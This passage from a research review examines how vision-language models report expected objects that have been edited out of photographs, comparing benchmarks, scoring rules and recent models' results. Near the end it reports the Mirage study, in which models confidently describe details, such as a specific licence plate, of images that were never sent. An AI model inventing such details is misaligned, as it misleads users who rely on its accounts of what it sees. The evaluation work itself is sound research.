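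Natural photographs also differ in more than their backgrounds. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes much of the accuracy loss on CounterAnimal to viewpoint, animal size and confusion between similar species. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) masked out the background, and the accuracy gap stayed at about 10 points for one CLIP model and about 6 for another.

Waterbirds, an older test, avoids most of these problems by placing the same cut-out birds on land and on water. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CLIP correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land but 90.5% on water. Here the background does seem to be responsible for the drop in accuracy.

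In *Investigating and Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Pretrained Vision-Language (CLIP) Models* (2024), Liu, Ji and colleagues ran a test closer to the false sink example. They gave CLIP one correct caption and 27 false ones for each of 1,500 photographs. Most of the false captions added one to three absent objects, chosen by POPE's random, popular and adversarial schemes. A widely used CLIP encoder scored the correct caption highest only 19% of the time, compared with 3.6% by chance.

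That result sounds worse than it is, because the correct caption has to beat all 27 false ones. A model that preferred the correct caption to any single false one 94% of the time, with independent errors, would do this only 19% of the time. The main results also pool the three schemes, so they don't show whether objects that usually appear with those in the image mislead CLIP more than random objects do.

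Liu and colleagues then trained two CLIP encoders on captions of this kind, and the larger one's score rose from 23.3% to 88.8%. Training on only 160 pictures raised its score from about 20% to 60%. The encoder may already have had most of the information, or it may have learned to recognize captions edited by GPT-4, which produced the false ones.

The researchers also retrained LLaVA-1.5 with the improved encoder. On photographs that included unfamiliar kinds of object, its accuracy on existence questions rose from 76.7% to 82.6%. The model also recognized fewer of the objects that were present (84.9%, down from 92.3%), so part of the gain came from answering "no" more often. In the free-description task, the share of descriptions with a false object fell only slightly, from 58.2% to 56.8%.

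CLIP may score poorly even when its encoder has kept the relevant detail, because it compares one summary of the picture with one summary of the caption. Models such as LLaVA instead receive features for each patch. *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that CLIP scored 83.3% on objects from POPE's random scheme, while LLaVA, using CLIP as its encoder, scored 91.3%. *Do Vision Encoders Truly Explain Object Hallucination?* (2025) improved CLIP's accuracy on Liu and colleagues' test by up to 39.6% with a more detailed scoring rule and no training. It concludes that the encoder may not be the main cause of object hallucination.

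### Photographs with the object removed

In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) painted the main object out of 1,137 ImageNet photographs with image-repair software and checked the results by eye. Six models, including one CLIP model, still chose the missing object's category from 1,000 options 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

Surroundings alone can therefore suggest a particular absent object. But these models had to choose a category and couldn't answer that the object was missing, so the result doesn't yet show a prior overriding what the image shows. The software that removed the objects may also have left traces of them. Xiao and colleagues had avoided such software because it might, for example, fill a gap in a flower with an insect.

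Bersch and colleagues also put other objects into the empty scenes. In all 35 models they tested, accuracy fell as the new object became less like the original, typically by 9 to 19 points between the most and least similar objects.

To see what went wrong, they read a label from each patch inside one classifier trained only on images and labels. In some of the failures, many patches indicated the right object but the final answer was wrong, though the right label was nearly always among the classifier's top five. Visual evidence can therefore be overridden even without a language model. But these cases became only modestly more common as the mismatch grew. Most of the extra errors came from pictures in which few patches indicated the right object.

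Other studies allow a model to report that nothing is there, but their models include a language model. *SpurLens* (2025) searched for cues that trigger false reports and found that a bird feeder was the strongest cue for LLaVA to report a bird that wasn't there. *CFCamo* (Li, Yoshie and Ieiri, 2026) removed camouflaged objects from photographs and gave models an explicit way to answer that there was no target. One model trained to locate such objects still drew a box in 38% of the pictures. The researchers attribute this to training in which every picture had a target, which is a different fault from expecting certain objects to appear together.

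None of these studies tests a CLIP-type encoder on both a kitchen image with the sink edited out and its matched image, with "there is no sink" as a possible answer. That experiment would measure the encoder's contribution to the false report much more directly.

### When the use of context becomes an error

Even so, the language model may not be the only source of the prior. If the stove and cabinets push the encoder's features towards "sink", the language model receives biased input. Preference training that leaves the encoder unchanged would then have to teach the language model to correct for that bias. In other cases, the encoder may represent the bare worktop well and the language model may still report a sink, but other experiments are needed to establish this.

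Using context is often right, as the earlier experiments with hidden objects showed. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, a standard classifier needed the background to classify about 35% of the pictures correctly. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (2025) therefore reports results separately for test sets where the background is important and those where it is uninformative or misleading. It also tests a learned method of combining a prediction from the object with one from the whole image. This method helped when the test pictures resembled the training pictures but did not generalize well to others.

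Using context becomes an error in prior override, for example when a stove and cabinets lead a model to report a sink even though the worktop is plainly bare. A researcher can test for this by keeping the worktop's pixels fixed and changing the rest of the room. If people can see that there is no sink in every version, the model's answer should not change.

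## Building a scene with the expected object taken out

A researcher who wants to set the prior against the picture can edit a kitchen photograph in several ways. The obvious one is to remove the sink. Others are to replace it with something unlikely, to add something unlikely elsewhere, or to change only the objects around the place where a sink would go. A wrong answer means something different in each case:

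| Edit | Question | Correct answer | Meaning of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the sink | Is there a sink? | No | The model named an expected object that is absent |
| Replace the sink with a suitcase | Is there a suitcase? | Yes | The model missed an unlikely object |
| Add a suitcase and keep the sink | Is there a suitcase? | Yes | The model missed an unlikely object |
| Remove the stove from a kitchen that has no sink | Is there a sink? | No, before and after | The model named an absent object; fewer such errors after the edit would show the stove's influence |

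Removing the expected object is the most direct test for prior override. In the log-odds formula, the stove and cabinets keep the prior term high, while the bare worktop should make the evidence term negative. Replacing the sink with a suitcase changes two things at once, because the suitcase also fills the space where the model might otherwise wrongly report a sink. Adding an unexpected object tests for the opposite error, in which a low prior makes the model miss something visible.

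Changing the surroundings gives the cleanest comparison, because the worktop's pixels stay the same and only the prior should change. But this measures only how much one companion object, such as a stove, adds to the prior, and a kitchen without a stove may still strongly suggest a sink.

Wu, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *AutoHallusion*, tried removal and two kinds of insertion on the same models. They asked the model under test which objects belonged in a scene. Then they either pasted in an object that didn't fit (such as a cooking pot in an office), pasted in one of two objects that usually appear together and asked about the other (such as a coffee maker and coffee beans), or removed an object that fitted well. When asked whether objects were present in computer-generated scenes, GPT-4V-Turbo, a leading model at the time, answered wrongly for 93% of scenes with an ill-fitting object,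 91.5% of those with one of a pair and 69.5% of those with an object removed.

The researchers asked several questions about each scene, some with misleading extra text, and these figures give the share of scenes where any answer was wrong or contradicted another, rather than an error rate. In a more useful comparison, they kept the size of the pasted object constant and varied how well it suited the scene. GPT-4V-Turbo gave at least one wrong answer about the object's presence in 62% of scenes when the object was out of place, 50.5% when it was random and 27.5% when it suited the scene.

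An object's size mattered about as much as whether it fit the scene. In images 1,024 pixels wide, the figure for out-of-place objects fell from 78.5% when the object was 100 pixels wide to 43.5% when it was 400 pixels wide. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the vision encoder, so inserting objects partly tests how well the model sees small things. They also acknowledge that their inserted objects look pasted in.

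### Asking the same question before and after removal

For *BEAF*, Moon, Nam and colleagues (2024) made 1,727 edited copies of 500 MSCOCO photographs, removing every object of one type from each copy. Software outlined the objects, widened the outlines slightly and filled the areas inside to match the surroundings. People then sorted the results and repaired those with leftover shadows, afterimages or fragments. One unsatisfactory image still contained a faucet. The researchers point out that even a small remnant, such as a cat's tail, lets people and models infer what used to be there.

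They asked the same existence question about the original and the edited image, which allows four combinations of answers. The table gives the percentage of each for two of the models:

| Before removal | After removal | Name in *BEAF* | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Shikra-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (right) | No (right) | True understanding | 24.3 | 52.7 |
| Yes (right) | Yes (wrong) | Stubbornness, positive | 72.0 | 31.2 |
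| No (wrong) | No (right) | Stubbornness, negative | 3.5 | 15.7 |
| No (wrong) | Yes (wrong) | Ignorance | 0.2 | 0.4 |

LLaVA-1.5-13B usually still answered "yes" after the object was removed. Its overall accuracy of 74.9% on the dataset hides this problem because most of the questions were about other objects. Shikra did better, but the matched images show that it also missed about one in six of the objects before they were removed.

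Moon and colleagues removed objects whether or not the rest of the scene suggested them. Remotes, vases and traffic lights were among the objects whose removal the models most often missed. But many sofas have no remote control on them, so a "yes" after one is removed could come from a general tendency to answer "yes" or from poor image recognition. To show that co-occurrence causes the errors, a study would have to compare expected objects with unexpected ones of similar size.

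The researchers also counted how often a model changed its answer about an object they had not edited, which happened for 5% to 7% of such questions. Some of these changes are probably random effects of the edit, but others may have occurred because the edit removed an object that usually appears with the one in question. In one picture, Shikra recognized a book until the researchers removed the couch.

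### Replacing an object with an unlikely one

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-HalBench*, justify replacement with a causal model. It has four variables: the image *X*, the question *Q*, the answer *Y* and the co-occurrence bias *C*, meaning the patterns of objects that appear together in the training data. The arrows show what influences what:

$$X\to Y,\qquad Q\to Y,\qquad C\to X,\qquad C\to Y$$

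Because *C* influences both the image and the answer, the two can agree even if the model ignores the object in question. With skis, for example, a model can usually answer "yes" correctly just because it sees a person. Replacing the person with a bear breaks the usual link between *C* and *X*. Causal theory calls such a change an intervention and writes it as *do*. The researchers measure its average effect as

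$$\text{effect}=E[Y\mid do(X=X_{\text{edited}}),Q]-E[Y\mid X,Q]$$

where *Y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The effect is therefore the accuracy on edited images minus the accuracy on originals. The notation doesn't remove the practical difficulty that accuracy may also fall because the edit damaged the skis. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that painting in a bear only approximates the intervention in their diagram.

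To build each image, the researchers picked an object to replace (the person) and a companion to keep (the skis). They listed the objects that least often appear with the companion, and Google's Gemini chose one that would fit the space. Gemini also wrote a description of the new scene to guide an inpainting model (software that fills in a marked area of an image). After discarding poor results by hand, the researchers kept 1,387 counterfactual images made from 757 MSCOCO photographs. They asked about the companion, the new object, and absent objects that usually accompany the replaced object, such as a snowboard.

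The table shows the results for five of the nine models. The last column, calculated from the published accuracies, gives the share of companions each model missed in the original photographs.

| Model | Fall in accuracy on companion (points) | Rise in accuracy on absent objects (points) | Missed the unlikely object | Missed the companion before editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 4.5 | 1.1 | 6.8% | 9.1% |
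| Kimi-VL-A3B | 5.4 | 10.2 | 7.4% | 9.0% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 2.8 | 7.1 | 29.3% | 11.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.8 | 0.5 | 27.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 1.5 | 12.4% | 20.9% |

The questions about absent objects are the most relevant to the false sink. Neither picture contains a snowboard, so a model that reports one less often once the person is removed was probably relying on the person. The effect was substantial for Kimi-VL and InternVL2.5, 2.8 points for a third model, and at most 1.5 points for the other six.

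Missing the bear is an omission, although the paper calls it a hallucination, and the miss rate alone does not show that the bear's unlikeliness caused the error. Six of the nine models missed the unlikely object less often than they had missed ordinary companion objects in the original photographs. This comparison is rough because the two groups of objects may differ in size and visibility. Still, Qwen2.5-VL's 27.3% miss rate looks more like a general tendency to answer "no" than a particular difficulty with unlikely objects.

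Free descriptions changed more. For the seven models with published results, the share of captions with a false object was 20 to 30 percentage points higher on edited images than on the originals. For LLaVA-NeXT, it rose from about 11% to 39%. The figures for the originals are derived from the paper's figures for all images and for edited images alone.

Part of this rise may come from the scoring, because CHAIR relies partly on human-written captions and the edited images presumably have none of their own. Even so, results on existence questions changed only slightly, which is a reason to test both captioning and existence questions.

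### Choosing what to remove by counting pairs

Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ReactBench*, used co-occurrence counts to decide what to remove. They took pairs of related objects from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with detailed labels. They kept a pair *A* and *B* if the objects appeared together at least 50 times and

$$\max\{P(B\mid A),\,P(A\mid B)\}\ge 0.2$$

where *P*(*B*|*A*) is the share of images with *A* that also contain *B*. A language model wrote an instruction to erase one of the two, and an image editor carried it out. The results include a skateboard without wheels, a baseball glove without a ball and a hot dog without mustard. This part of the benchmark has 1,595 images and 12 questions about each.

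A 20% co-occurrence threshold does not guarantee a strong expectation. If only 20% of images with a glove contain a ball, the log-odds of a ball are log(0.2/0.8), or about −1.4, so a well-calibrated prior would favour "no". The true share is probably higher, because labels omit some of the objects in an image, but it could still be too low to create a strong expectation.

The rule also accepts a pair when the probability is high in only one direction. Most microwaves stand on counters, but most counters have no microwave, so a counter with its microwave erased would give a model little reason to expect one. A test of the prior needs scenes where *P*(removed object | remaining scene) is high.

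The models that Zhou and colleagues tested averaged 61.5% accuracy on yes/no questions, 50.4% on multiple-choice questions and 22.1% on short written answers. They averaged 57.8% on direct questions, but only 31.6% on questions that offered two absent things, such as whether the hot dog had mustard or a bicycle on it. Such questions falsely imply that one of the two is present, which adds to whatever the scene suggests. These accuracies come only from edited images, so a model could also raise them by denying objects more readily in general.

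The researchers had a language model classify wrong answers by the reasoning that preceded them. It attributed 35% to the scene, 33% to an activity (such as inferring a ball from a game of baseball) and 27% to completing an object with a missing part. The written reasoning may not reflect what caused an answer, but the set does mix expectations about scenes with expectations about single objects, as these categories illustrate.

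### How the Masked-Object-Hallucination benchmark selects its images

Yang and colleagues took a different approach, keeping only the edited images that made models fail. The pipeline for their Masked-Object-Hallucination benchmark has five steps:

1. The detector Grounding DINO searches an MSCOCO photograph for the 80 types of object that CHAIR covers, with a similar synonym list. Only detections above a confidence threshold count.
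2. The pipeline masks every detected object of one type and runs the detector again. It repeats this until the detector no longer finds the object.
3. A vision-language model writes ten detailed descriptions of the masked image. Its words are sampled at random according to their probabilities, so the descriptions differ.
4. The image stays in the set for that model if at least five of the ten descriptions name the masked object.
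5. The final benchmark keeps only images that passed this test for every model used, which included LLaVA-1.5 and several members of the Qwen-VL family.

The researchers sorted the remaining images, about 800, by hand into ten settings. Four are outdoor places (streets, railroads, waterfronts and ski resorts), four are kinds of room (kitchens, bathrooms, offices and dining rooms), and the last two cover other outdoor scenes and other indoor scenes. The models tended to invent boats at waterfronts, trains on railroads and sinks in bathrooms. In one example, LLaVA-1.5-7B described a group of children as being around a dining table that the mask had covered.

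These patterns fit the co-occurrence account but do not show how strongly each setting suggests each object. Trains may dominate the railroad images partly because most railroad photographs had a train to mask. A better measure would divide the number of images in which the models invented a train by the number in which the pipeline had masked one.

Keeping the failures also inflates the error rate, even if all images are equally difficult. Suppose a model names the masked object in 30% of its descriptions of any image. About 15% of the images will then reach five out of ten by chance:

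$$P(\text{at least 5 of 10})=\sum_{k=5}^{10}\binom{10}{k}\,0.3^{k}\,0.7^{10-k}\approx 0.15$$

In the descriptions used to select the images, the model named the object 54% of the time. In new descriptions of the same images, the rate would fall back to 30% without any training. The published results may include such a drop. Qwen2.5-VL-7B named the object in 47.0% of descriptions, even though images were selected only if each model used for selection named it at least half the time. A different prompt, or a different size of model used for selection, could also explain the drop.

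LLaVA-1.5-7B named the masked object in 68.6% of its descriptions, but the images had been selected because it and several other models had already failed on them. Generating new descriptions corrects for chance but not for this selection. Estimating how often the model fails on masked photographs in general would require including the images that the filter rejected. The selection also makes it hard to judge the effect of training, because the original model helped to choose the images and almost any change to it is likely to lower the error rate on them.

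Selection also complicates the comparison between descriptions and existence questions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "yes" to only 3.6% of questions about the masked object, compared with an error rate of 47.0% in descriptions. Some gap was to be expected, because Yang and colleagues selected images on which descriptions went wrong but did not select for wrong answers to questions. They suggest that errors accumulate in long answers. LLaVA-1.5-13B had similar error rates on the two tasks, 67.9% in descriptions and 69.5% on questions.

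### When the edit itself affects the answer

Masking an object hides it but doesn't show that it is absent. If a black rectangle the size of a train lies across a railway track, a person might well guess that it hides a train. The evidence term in the log-odds formula is then close to 0, whereas a photograph of an empty track would make it negative. The benchmark partly addresses this by limiting its question to "visible" objects. Naming the train still violates that instruction, but it doesn't clearly show that the model overrode evidence of an empty track.

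The mask is also easy to notice. The preference training that Yang and colleagues tested used masked images from the same pipeline, so a model could learn to be cautious whenever it sees a large black area. In one of their examples, the original model describes a park with a bench and a person, while the trained model describes a tree trunk with "the surrounding area being black". The second description may be accurate, but good results on such images do not show that the model would also avoid mentioning a sink when describing a kitchen with a bare worktop.

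If the detector misses an object that is still partly visible, the benchmark counts a correct description as a hallucination. Repeated masking reduces this risk, but a detector that infers the object from its surroundings will keep reporting the object after it has been covered, and the pipeline will keep masking areas that never contained it.

There is evidence that Grounding DINO can make the second kind of error. *MissingBench-Verified* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) contains 452 pairs of images, each with an original and an edited version in which an object lacks an essential part, such as a bicycle's handlebar. At its default threshold, Grounding DINO reported the part in 90% of the originals and 89% of the edited images. Parts are probably harder to detect than whole objects, so its error rate in Yang and colleagues' pipeline may be much lower. Adjusting the threshold does not solve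 the problem for them, because a low threshold lets in false detections and a high one discards real objects.

The synonym list can also create errors. It counts "street light" as a traffic light and "pancake" as a cake, so a model that correctly mentions a street light could appear to have invented a traffic light.

Inpainting avoids the black area, but the software may fill the gap with an object that usually appears there. In a kitchen worktop, it might paint another sink, and a model that reported a sink would then be right. *ERASCORE* (2026), a method for scoring removals, includes a test for newly invented objects. The test separated such fillings from clean ones with a score of 0.86, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score fell to 0.48 when the test assessed the masked area as a whole instead of searching it for separate objects.

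One way to check whether an inpainting model's priors produced a result is to repeat the experiment with a different inpainting model. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) compared how people and vision-language models describe scenes after an object has been removed. It then regenerated every edited image with an inpainting model of a different design, and the gap between people and vision-language models remained. This makes it less likely that one inpainting model's priors produced the gap, although both inpainting models could share some priors.

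Even a removal that looks clean can leave traces across the whole image. Luo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell edited images from originals using one vision-language model's internal features. It did about as well with features from an area far from the missing part (0.734 on the same scale) as with those from where the part had been (0.727). For 64% of their images, a generative editor had redrawn the photograph, often at a different resolution. A model trained on such pairs could learn to detect the editing instead of the missing object.

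*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) removed one object from each of its MSCOCO images to identify cases where a model could still "detect" it from context, since these would confound its study of where models find visual information. Those cases are the most useful ones for studying the prior, provided that nothing left in the edited image reveals the object.

### A checklist for building the test

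- **Use matched images and treat them alike.** Ask the same question about the edited image and its original, and report both results. Pass the original through the same software as well, or have the software edit an unimportant patch of it, so that traces of editing do not distinguish the two.
- **Have people check the images without knowing which ones are edited.** Luo and colleagues gave three annotators all the originals and edited images in random order, with the same question that the models received. They redid an edit if at least two annotators still saw the part or found the image obviously artificial. The annotators correctly reported the part as missing in 98% of their answers about the final edited images, while nine models from 2026 did so for only 40% to 70% of those images. Yet the annotators rated the edited images 2.8 out of 5 for visible editing flaws, compared with 1.4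 for the originals, so passing this check does not mean that an edit is invisible.
- **Put a mask of equal size over an unexpected object.** Suppose a model names a masked sink in 60% of its descriptions. If it also names a masked suitcase in 50%, the edges of the masks are probably giving both objects away. If it names the suitcase in only 1%, remnants are a much less likely explanation. A mask over a blank wall, in a kitchen that never had a sink, would show whether the mask itself changes what the model reports.
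- **Separate selection from scoring.** Choose difficult images with one group of models and measure error rates on another. If the same model has to do both, generate new descriptions for scoring. Keep a random sample of the rejected images, so that the results also cover scenes that nobody chose for their difficulty.
- **Make the test images by a different method from the training images.** A model trained on black masks should face inpainted removals and ordinary photographs of kitchens that never had a sink. The photographs themselves must also be different. Yang and colleagues used separate sets, taking test images from MSCOCO and training images from Visual Genome. Anyone repeating this should check for duplicates, because Visual Genome itself draws on MSCOCO photographs.

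## Asking the question, scoring the answer, and how recent models do

After preparing an edited kitchen image and its match, a researcher has to decide what to ask about them and how to score the replies. Both choices can change how strong the prior seems.

### Three ways to ask

An existence question, such as "Is there a sink?", is easy to score but has only two possible answers. A wrong "yes" doesn't show whether the model overrode the image, couldn't make out the worktop where a sink would be, or answers "yes" to every question.

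A multiple-choice question can separate some of these cases. If the options for a six-fingered hand are four, five, six and seven fingers, "five" is the expected answer, while "four" or "seven" is more likely a miscount. But listing the expected answer may also prompt the error the researcher wants to detect.

The prompt in a description task doesn't name any objects, so this task is the closest to everyday use. It is also the hardest to score, because a description can leave out the sink without denying that there is one.

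Vo and colleagues asked two kinds of question about the same pictures in VLMBias, their May 2025 benchmark of altered animals, logos, flags, game boards and other familiar things. The five models they tested (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) averaged 17.05% accuracy on open questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Without the yes/no questions about optical illusions, on which the models did no better than chance, the average is 11.4%. People with limited time scored between about 45% and 96%, so some of the pictures are hard for people too.

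On yes/no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", the models averaged 25.11% on the altered pictures and 100% on the originals. On the altered pictures, they gave the expected answer about as often when counting (75.70%) as when answering yes or no (74.89%). Accuracy was higher on yes/no questions mainly because a count can also be wrong in other ways, as 7.25% of the counts were.

Results from existence questions and descriptions can differ much more, as they did for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on Yang and colleagues' masked photographs. A study that tests preference training with only one of these formats could therefore miss most of what the training changed or failed to change.

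Phrasing can also change a model's answer. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) presents ten cases in which only the phrasing of the text changed, while its meaning and the image stayed the same. In one, a girl is smelling a mushroom that a woman holds up to her. The new phrasing cut the prior probability of the word "nose" from 0.998 to 0.148, and the model's answer changed from "nose" to "face". The paper selected these cases, so they don't show how often rephrasing changes an answer.

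### Why the matched image needs a score too

Suppose a researcher shows four imaginary models 100 edited kitchens and their 100 matched images, and asks each time whether there is a sink:

| Model | Wrong "yes" on edited images | Correct "yes" on matched images | Pairs with both answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no" | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always answers "yes" | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Answers at random | 50% | 50% | 25% |
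| Usually uses the image | 10% | 95% | 85–90% |

The model that always answers "no" is the best of the four if judged on the first column alone, although it ignores the image. It does badly on the second column because it also answers "no" whenever there is a sink. The third column is the strictest test because no fixed answer can be right for both images of a pair.

This problem matters for preference training because rewarding a model for denying absent objects may teach it to say "no" more often. POPE guards against a general habit of saying "no" by including questions about objects that are present, but these differ from the absent objects it tests. A model that had learned to deny sinks specifically could do well on POPE's questions about ovens and still fail on the matched kitchens.

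Descriptions need the same control. Training might, for example, cut false mentions of a sink from 60% to 20% of the edited images, and correct mentions from 90% to 30% of the matched images. Both rates would have fallen by two thirds, so the model may have learned only to mention sinks less often.

### CDH-Bench and the size of the drop

Chen and colleagues designed CDH-Bench, released in March 2026, around this comparison. It has 300 pairs of generated images, each with an altered picture and a normal partner. In 100 pairs the altered picture shows an unusual number of something, in 100 an unusual attribute (a blue banana), and in 100 an unusual relation (a mouse hunting a cat). The model sees one picture at a time and answers a yes/no question and a four-option question about it. The main scores are:

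$$\text{accuracy drop}=\text{accuracy on matched images}-\text{accuracy on altered images}$$

$$\text{relative prior dependency}=\frac{\text{accuracy drop}}{\text{accuracy on matched images}}$$

$$\text{commonsense collapse rate}=\frac{\text{errors on altered images that give the expected answer}}{\text{all errors on altered images}}$$

On the multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.4 mini was right about 283 of the 300 matched images (94.3%) and 160 of the altered ones (53.3%). The drop of 41.0 points is 43.5% of its accuracy on matched images, and this percentage is its relative prior dependency. Of its 140 errors on altered images, 110 gave the expected answer, a collapse rate of 78.6%. If the errors had been spread evenly over the three wrong options, the rate would have been about 33%.

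Relative prior dependency does not isolate the effect of the prior, because accuracy also falls if the altered pictures are harder to read. The collapse rate helps separate these two causes, but only when a question has more than two options. On a yes/no question, every wrong answer is the one the prior predicts, so the rate is always 100%. The paper's comparison of Qwen models averages the yes/no and multiple-choice rates, which raises the smallest model's rate from 73.5% to 86.8%.

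The table shows the accuracy of all eight systems in the main comparison. The last two columns are for multiple-choice questions. The final column, calculated from the published percentages, gives the share of all altered images on which a system chose the expected answer.

| Model | Yes/no, altered | Yes/no, matched | Choice, altered | Choice, matched | Collapse rate | Expected answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
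| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.3% | 87.7% | 81.7% | 89.0% | 58.2% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83.7% | 91.3% | 71.7% | 94.3% | 71.8% | 20.3% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 76.7% | 91.7% | 64.7% | 91.7% | 77.4% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 75.9% | 94.0% | 74.4% | 95.6% | 81.7% | 20.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 75.7% | 93.3% | 64.7% | 94.0% | 85.9% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.0% | 88.3% | 66.0% | 87.3% | 74.5% | 25.3% |
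| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.0% | 93.3% | 53.3% | 94.3% | 78.6% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.7% | 93.3% | 58.9% | 94.7% | 73.2% | 30.1% |

The final column is often more useful than the collapse rate, which depends on how many other errors a model makes. For example, Kimi K2.5 has a higher collapse rate than GPT-5.4 mini but chose the expected answer on fewer pictures.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better on altered pictures than on matched ones in the yes/no format, giving an accuracy drop of −2.7 points. The form of the questions may explain this. One question is "Does the mouth have 2 rows of teeth and not 3 rows?", for which "no" is right on the altered picture and "yes" on the matched one. A model that always answered "no" would have a drop of −100 points, the best possible score if lower is better. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that cautious models may gain from this. Averaging the two accuracies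 removes the advantage, because any fixed answer then scores 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro still comes first on that average, with 89.0%, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.4.

Its few remaining errors also look different from those of the other models. On the multiple-choice questions about unusual counts, it made 21 errors. Only 9 of them gave the normal count, not far above the 7 expected if errors were spread evenly across the wrong answers. It was also wrong about 20 of the 100 matched pictures. Most of these errors were probably miscounts. But on unusual attributes, 13 of its 16 errors gave the expected answer.

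The average drop across the eight systems was 16.4 points for yes/no questions and 25.7 for multiple choice. Chen and colleagues conclude that models fall back on the prior more when the expected answer is among the options. Guessing accounts for some of the difference, because a guess is right half the time on a yes/no question and a quarter of the time with four options. About 8% of the multiple-choice answers on altered images were wrong but not the expected answer. If those came from random guesses, guessing would explain about 4 points of the 8-point difference between the formats in accuracy on altered images.

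### ViSiP-Bench and the model's own expectation

CDH-Bench fixes the expected answer in advance, but priors differ between models. *Seeing is Believing* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compared the priors of six models and found that agreement fell below 80%. It also found that models could answer over 15% of the questions in existing benchmarks correctly with no image. Some of those answers were correct by chance, and others came from unusual priors. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, for example, has a prior that dolphins are pink, which would let it pass a test with a pink dolphin without using the image.

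A third cause was wording that hints at the answer, such as asking what is unusual about the colour of a rose. Some of CDH-Bench's multiple-choice questions have this flaw, including "What is unusual about the whale's environment?"

Ma and colleagues' own benchmark, ViSiP-Bench, appeared in October 2026. It has 4,500 pictures of things that are rare but possible, such as a square watermelon, each with a four-option question. Annotators found photographs on the web where they could and used image generators for the rest. The model first answers without the picture, which gives its blank answer, and then answers the same prompt with the picture. The prior adherence rate is

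$$\text{prior adherence}=\frac{\text{questions where the model repeats a wrong blank answer}}{\text{questions where its blank answer was wrong}}$$

A question that the model already answers correctly without the picture is left out, because repeating that answer would reveal nothing.

GPT-5.5 gave a correct blank answer to 39 of the 4,500 questions, leaving 4,461. With the picture, it repeated its blank answer on 26.0% of these, answered correctly on 69.9% and chose a different wrong option on the other 4%. That 26.0% adherence rate was the lowest of the 24 models tested. The rate was 28.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, 30.0% for the open-weight model InternVL3.5-38B and 30.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer models since.

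Adherence has to be read alongside accuracy, because a model that picked options at random would score 25%, better than any of these models. The proportion of errors that repeat the blank answer is more informative. It was between 87% and 90% for the three commercial models, whereas errors spread evenly across the three wrong options would give 33%.

However, ViSiP-Bench doesn't include matched, ordinary versions of its scenes, so it can't show whether a model could read them. A model that can't read a picture clearly will also tend to repeat the answer it gave for a blank image.

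A second score, visual information gain, measures how much the picture changes the model's confidence in the correct answer:

$$\text{gain}=\log\frac{p_V}{1-p_V}-\log\frac{p_B}{1-p_B}$$

Here *p*<sub>V</sub> is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer with the picture, and *p*<sub>B</sub> is the probability without it. (A tiny constant, omitted here, keeps the result finite.) If the picture raises the probability from 2% to 60%, the gain is 0.4 − (−3.9), or 4.3. The calculation needs the model's internal probabilities, so Ma and colleagues report it only for open-weight models.

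The score can rise without the model getting more answers right. For example, increasing the probability of an already correct answer from 99% to 99.99% adds 4.6. InternVL3-78B has an average gain of 12.8, compared with 9.9 for the 38B version, but their adherence rates are almost identical.

In the log-odds formula from the start, the gain equals the evidence term if the blank answer captures the whole prior. It plausibly does for a fact about one object, since the question "How many fingers does the hand have?" already suggests five. But "Is there a sink?" doesn't mention a kitchen, so the blank answer is unlikely to capture the whole prior for the missing sink.

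Suppose a model is undecided without the picture, so the log-odds of the correct answer, "no", start at 0. The kitchen surroundings then change them by −3 and the bare worktop by +2, for a gain of −1. This figure combines the prior and the evidence against it, which the researcher wanted to separate. Prior adherence has a similar fault here, because a model with a very strong co-occurrence prior might still answer "no" without the picture. A better baseline for scenes would be the same kitchen with only the worktop hidden, although the mask would cause other problems.

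### Answers about pictures that do not exist

Testing models without an image raises another difficulty, because they often fail to notice that it is missing. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images and sent them without the images to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models described visual details with no sign of doubt over 60% of the time. When asked for the number on a licence plate, Gemini 3 Pro answered that it was a Texas plate reading BYR 3342. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models described details of the missing images 90% to 100% of the time.

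This shows that a confident, detailed description is not evidence that a model used an image. It is not a case of prior override, because there is no image for the prior to override.

Asadi and colleagues also ran four leading models on six standard benchmarks with the images removed, and found that the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. These percentages include lucky guesses, so they overstate how much the models worked out from the text. GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% on the MMMU-Pro benchmark with images and 47.9% without, so it kept 63% of its accuracy. Guessing among the four options would score 25%. Above that level, GPT-5.1 scored 51.0 points with images and 22.9 without, so it kept 45%.

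When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks they tried than when they left the image out without saying so. On MMMU-Pro, accuracy was higher without the notice in 23 of 30 subjects and lower in 5. The researchers suggest that a model uses different cues when it answers as if it had an image than when it has been told to guess.

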